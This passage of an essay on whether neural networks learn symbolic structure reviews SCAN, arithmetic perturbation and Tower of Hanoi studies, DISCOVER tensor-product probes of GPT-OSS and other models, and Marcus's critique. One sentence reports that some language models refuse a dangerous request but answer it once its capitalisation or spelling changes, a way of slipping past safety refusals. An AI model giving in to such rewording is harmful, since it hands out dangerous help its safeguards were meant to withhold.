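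Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that Smolensky's sums do not really contain their parts. The written sentence "cats chase dogs" contains the word "cats", but the list (4, −2, 3, 1) doesn't contain (1, 2) anywhere, and they doubted that an absent part can cause anything. They also objected that nothing forces a network to use such a scheme. Neither side could settle this by experiment at the time, because no network had learned enough language for anyone to examine how it stored a sentence.

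### Commands the network had not seen

Experimenters could at least test whether networks behaved systematically. Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without systematicity* (2017) introduced SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. They tested recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then the standard design for translation. With about 21,000 commands divided at random into training and test sets, the networks got almost every test command right. When the test commands required longer action sequences than any in training, the best network got about 21% right.

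In the most telling test, the training data included "jump" only on its own, along with a full range of commands for other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "look around right". The networks then had to carry out commands like "jump twice". The best network got about 1% of them right, while a child who knows "jump" and "walk twice" can do this immediately.

Researchers disagreed about how much this proved. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), Loula, Baroni and Lake made the test fairer by using only words the networks had already seen in combinations. The networks generalised considerably more, but still showed no sign of having extracted the rules. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones on SCAN, but the convolutional networks'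 errors followed no pattern, which suggests they hadn't fully mastered any rule either.

Lake and Baroni reported a success in 2023, in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They used an ordinary transformer with no symbolic parts and changed how they trained it. The network practised on a long series of small languages, each with its own randomly generated grammar, whereas a network normally learns one fixed set of word meanings. Each exercise gave a few worked examples, in which a word might appear only on its own, and then a command that combined it with other words. Memorising meanings didn't help because they changed each time, so the network had to learn how to work out a new language from a few examples. This kind of training is called meta-learning.

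Lake and Baroni gave a language of this kind to 25 people, who studied 14 examples and then answered 10 questions. The network took the same test:

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Answers exactly right | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Right when the answer was longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that translated word by word | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The close match in the first row is less impressive than it looks because the researchers deliberately included human-like mistakes in the training answers, at about the rate people make them. More importantly, the most successful of ten training runs got everything right when it gave its best answer rather than a randomly sampled one. On SCAN's "jump" test, a version of the method reduced the error rate to below 1%.

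This disproves the claim that an ordinary network can't behave systematically. It doesn't fully meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand, because they wanted an explanation of why thought is always systematic, and the network became systematic only after training for it. The method also failed on the SCAN commands that require longer action sequences than those in training.

### Altered and longer puzzles

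Language models could already solve many problems, so researchers could run a new kind of test, checking whether the solutions survived small changes. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple took 100 school arithmetic problems and produced 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions, and much worse when the researchers added a sentence that sounded relevant but wasn't. In one problem Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and the researchers added that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model in the study, fell from about 95% to 77% on problems with such sentences.

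Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied that many of the drops in accuracy after names and numbers were changed could be due to chance, and that the new numbers tended to be larger, which made the arithmetic harder. Their reply doesn't explain why models subtracted the kiwis. A program that represents the problem as a sum wouldn't subtract them, but a system that associates such phrases with subtraction might.

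In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models that reason at length before answering. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 7 disks need 127 moves and 10 need 1,023. The models did well on small stacks, but their accuracy fell to zero or close to it by ten disks. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt barely helped, which suggests that they were not reliably executing it as a program would.

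Alex Lawsen replied within days that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out long answers. The longest answers would have exceeded the models' output limits, and some versions of another puzzle, about crossing a river, had no solution. When Lawsen asked models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, they wrote correct ones. The output limit can't explain the failures at ten disks, though, because that puzzle takes only about a thousand moves, which is well within the limit.

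A small, steady error rate could explain why models suddenly fail at the Tower of Hanoi as disks are added. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time completes 7 disks 88% of the time, 10 disks 36% of the time and 12 disks less than 2% of the time, so a sudden collapse doesn't require a sudden loss of ability. Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant in effect tested this idea. They gave a small language model the procedure and one move at a time, and had several copies vote on each move. The system solved 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error.

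These results suggest that the models had the rule but applied it less reliably than a computer program would. The same is true of people, few of whom could write out a thousand moves without a mistake. However, the step-by-step voting was an external aid that someone had to design.

Models have improved a lot since then. RedNote's full marks at the 2026 olympiad and the winning score of 91% on ARC-AGI-2 both came on new problems, so the systems can't have memorised the answers. It is no longer plausible that these systems succeed only on problems close to ones they have seen. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, still found odd sensitivities. Some language models, for example, refuse a dangerous request but answer it when the capitalisation or spelling changes.

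### DISCOVER: replacing a network's vectors with an equation

Behaviour alone can't show whether a network has symbols inside, since a lookup table with enough entries could pass any finite test. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (August 2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, examined networks' internal vectors. They hypothesised that ordinary networks learn to use tensor products without being designed to.

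Their method, DISCOVER, has three steps. The researchers first choose a network and guess which fillers and roles it uses. They then fit a tensor product equation to the network's vectors. The equation contains a vector for each filler, a vector for each role, and final weights that can stretch, rotate and shift the result, since a network might hold the same structure in a form that nobody would recognise by eye. Finally, they replace the network's own vectors with the ones the equation calculates and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

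McCoy and colleagues began with small networks that reverse a list of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. The first half of each network turns the list into a single vector, and the second half produces the reversed list from that vector alone. They tested whether an equation could replace the first half by computing the vector from the letters and a role assigned to each, and they tried several kinds of role. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the replacement worked at least 99.98% of the time in all ten copies of the network they trained. When every letter had the same role, the equation recorded which letters were present but not their order, and the replacement failed. This orderless equation worked well for networks that sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

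This is stronger evidence than it may seem, because a tensor product equation is very restricted. For example, with roles counted from the left, the vector for Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, must equal the vector for V M Z. An arbitrary code would not obey such a rule. Extra adjustable numbers don't explain the success either, because the equation did worse with 729 role vectors based on each letter's neighbours than with 21 based on position counted from both ends. Across four network designs and three tasks, the equation with those 21 roles averaged at least 97% accuracy.

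### Seven language models

McCoy and colleagues then tested seven language models with public weights: Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. The largest, Gemma 3, has 27 billion weights, so all are far smaller and weaker than the best models of 2026, whose vectors outsiders can't examine. A language model produces a vector for every word at every layer. The researchers guessed that the vector for a full stop sums up the sentence before it, and trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from that vector alone. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the reconstruction was always right.

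The equation then replaced the vector. With the roles subject, verb and object, it was again always right on these simple sentences for all seven models. On more complicated sentences, roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on grammar, so the full stop seems to record mainly word order. Oddly, for GPT-OSS's middle layer, the separate network reconstructed 96% of the complicated sentences from the equation's vectors but only 71% from the model's own. McCoy and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has a noisy version of the structure and that the equation supplies a clean one. However, the equation also starts from the actual words in their actual order, so it can restore information that the model had partly lost.

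This test used the newly trained network for its evaluation, so it shows that the structure is there, but not that the seven models use it. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a harder experiment on GPT-OSS alone, OpenAI's open model with about 20 billion weights. They had it do six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting English sentences, such as turning them into questions. They replaced its vectors for the whole variable part of the input, at every layer, with vectors from the equation, then let the model produce its answer as usual. The largest drop in accuracy was 2.4 percentage points, in arithmetic. The roles that worked best were specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object", and each word's vector recorded the earlier words as well as the word itself.

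### Editing one part of a thought

If the parts are real, it should be possible to change one without changing the others. McCoy and colleagues tested this by subtracting the equation's vector for one role-filler pair from GPT-OSS's own vectors, adding the vector for another pair, and checking whether the model answered as if it had received a different input.

| Edit to GPT-OSS's vectors | Example | Success |
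|---|---|---|
| Change a number in a sum | −2 + 3 × −4 becomes −2 + 8 × −4, so the answer changes from −14 to −34 | 97.8% |
| Swap the positions of two numbers | The numbers stay the same but trade places | 97.8% |
| Move a letter to another list in a program | The program's output changes to match | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | "The economists stopped the polite tourists" becomes "The polite economists stopped the tourists" | 98.0% |
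| Move a relative clause | A "who" clause passes from object to subject | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase | A phrase such as "near the gardener" passes from object to subject | 89.2% |

Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. This is the best answer so far to Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that a part blended into a sum can't cause anything. Nobody can see the word "polite" in the model's vectors, but moving it changes what the model writes in the way the grammar requires. Edits that followed the sentence's structure worked well, while those that followed only word order mostly failed.

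A model might still store "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated labels, the scheme Fodor and Pylyshyn had criticised for leaving systematicity unexplained. To test this, McCoy and colleagues fitted the equation on examples that lacked certain pairs. For example, the examples might include "scientist" in other roles and other words as subjects, but never "scientist" as a subject. If the model stored unrelated labels, the equation could not work out the missing ones. It could still place the words from familiar pairs and guess where the others go. Three unfamiliar pairs have six possible arrangements, so a guess would be right 1/6 of the time, and with four it would be right 1/24 of the time. The equation did far better than guessing for almost every network. The exceptions were one design of small network on one letter task, and GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

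In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found similar structure in a different kind of network, a transformer that had learned from 20 million games of Othello given only as lists of moves. Earlier researchers had shown that the network keeps track of the board. Lee and colleagues could read the board from its vectors with 99% accuracy by treating the 64 squares as roles and the state of each square (empty, the player's own piece or the opponent's) as fillers. When they changed a square in this representation, the network's predictions of legal moves changed accordingly, with almost no errors.

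These findings make the failures on SCAN more puzzling, because a network that stores combinations systematically would be expected to handle new ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may organise only the combinations it includes. They compare this with a simple table of word vectors in which king − man + woman is close to queen. The relationship holds because training has shaped all four vectors. If "queen" had never occurred in the training text, its vector would be arbitrary, and nothing in the table would correct it. This explanation has not been tested in larger networks. If it is right, what a network stores can be orderly for combinations in its training data and unreliable for those just outside it, which is not what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant by systematic.

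### Eliminated, implemented or approximated

The best-known statement of the view that neural networks make symbols unnecessary is a 2015 review in *Nature* by Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who later shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning. They contrasted symbols, which have no internal structure that matters to their use and need carefully chosen rules of inference, with a network's large vectors, which support quick, intuitive inference without such rules. They expected operations on vectors to replace the manipulation of symbolic expressions by rules. In practice this has largely happened, but anyone who holds that networks make symbols unnecessary now has to explain why an equation made of symbols and roles can replace GPT-OSS's vectors almost without loss.

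Fodor and Pylyshyn's followers can say they predicted this, since networks became good at language and logic by implementing a symbol system. But a true symbol system would obey all 31 kinds of edit, and GPT-OSS obeyed about nine in ten. Its judgment of whether an argument is valid also wouldn't depend on the subject matter, whereas language models, like people, are worse at judging validity when the conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world.

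McCoy and colleagues therefore prefer an intermediate view, proposed by Smolensky in 1988, that networks approach symbol systems without fully becoming them. They think the departures may be useful, because much of language is a matter of degree, which strict symbol systems handle badly. This view fits the evidence best, but it is also the hardest to refute. McCoy and colleagues don't specify what brings networks closer to a symbol system, such as more training, greater size or less noise. Without that, almost any mixture of successes and failures counts in the theory's favour.

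Griffiths and colleagues, who include McCoy and Lake, also think that networks approximate symbols, but they think symbols describe the problem a system has to solve, while networks may describe the procedure it uses to solve it. They take this distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr. For example, the rules of arithmetic define the right answer for a child and a network alike, and neither needs to have those rules stored inside it. The DISCOVER results go further than Griffiths and colleagues did, because they suggest that symbolic structure is also part of how the network represents its input.

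### Marcus's doubts

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that the neural networks people usually build can't learn rules that apply to any input. In one of his examples, a network learns to copy binary numbers from training examples that all end in 0. When it then sees 1111, it answers 1110, whereas a person would copy the whole number. The network fails because its last output unit learned separately from the others and had only ever needed to produce 0. In 1999 Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-old babies who had heard patterns such as "ga ti ga" could tell them apart from patterns such as "ga ti ti", even when the syllables were new, which suggests that people can learn such rules very early.

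Transformers have largely solved the copying example. Griffiths and colleagues describe components called induction heads, which many transformers develop in training. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what followed it, largely regardless of what the words are. This works because a transformer uses the same weights at every position and can look up information elsewhere in the text, much as a computer program fetches a value from memory. Marcus never denied that a network could implement symbols, so he can treat such components as support for his view.

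Marcus's remaining complaint is that neural networks are unreliable. When Apple's Tower of Hanoi study appeared, he pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with AI in 1957, and argued that language models are no substitute for well-specified conventional algorithms. He is plainly right about the Tower of Hanoi, which a few lines of code can solve without error, and this reliability is one reason he and Belle recommend hybrids. It is a weaker argument about what networks contain, because models can write that code themselves.

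### Symbolic structure without symbolic rules

A good description of how a network stores its input doesn't show what the network does with that input. McCoy and colleagues say they studied representations, not the processes that build or use them. Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis required both symbol structures and processes that operate on them, so DISCOVER is at most evidence that neural networks meet the first requirement.

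GPT-OSS got 76% of the syllogisms right, and it did about equally well when its vectors came from the equation. So the model can have a clean symbolic record of the premises and still draw the wrong conclusion in roughly a quarter of cases. A logic program with the same record would make no errors. The model must be doing something other than strictly applying rules to get from the premises to the answer, and nobody has yet fully described what. Researchers have traced circuits inside language models for some narrow tasks, but Griffiths and colleagues note that these explanations often fail when the wording changes slightly.

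The researchers also chose tasks that suited symbols, and they supplied the roles themselves. A short program could do each task perfectly. Nobody has shown that the same equation can describe how a model represents a joke, a loose comparison or an ordinary paragraph of a novel, the kinds of text that Cyc's engineers found hard to put into logic.

The networks also learned from people who already use symbols. Their training text includes grammatical sentences, computer code and worked mathematics, so one would expect them to pick up its structure. Even the Othello network learned from a game with exact rules. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a child learns language from 10 million to 100 million words, while a large model uses trillions. Networks trained on as much language as a child gets are much less capable and so far lack strong symbolic abilities. McCoy and colleagues conclude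 that symbolic structure can emerge in a system that didn't start with it, but allow that a learner with as little data as a child may need some of it from birth.
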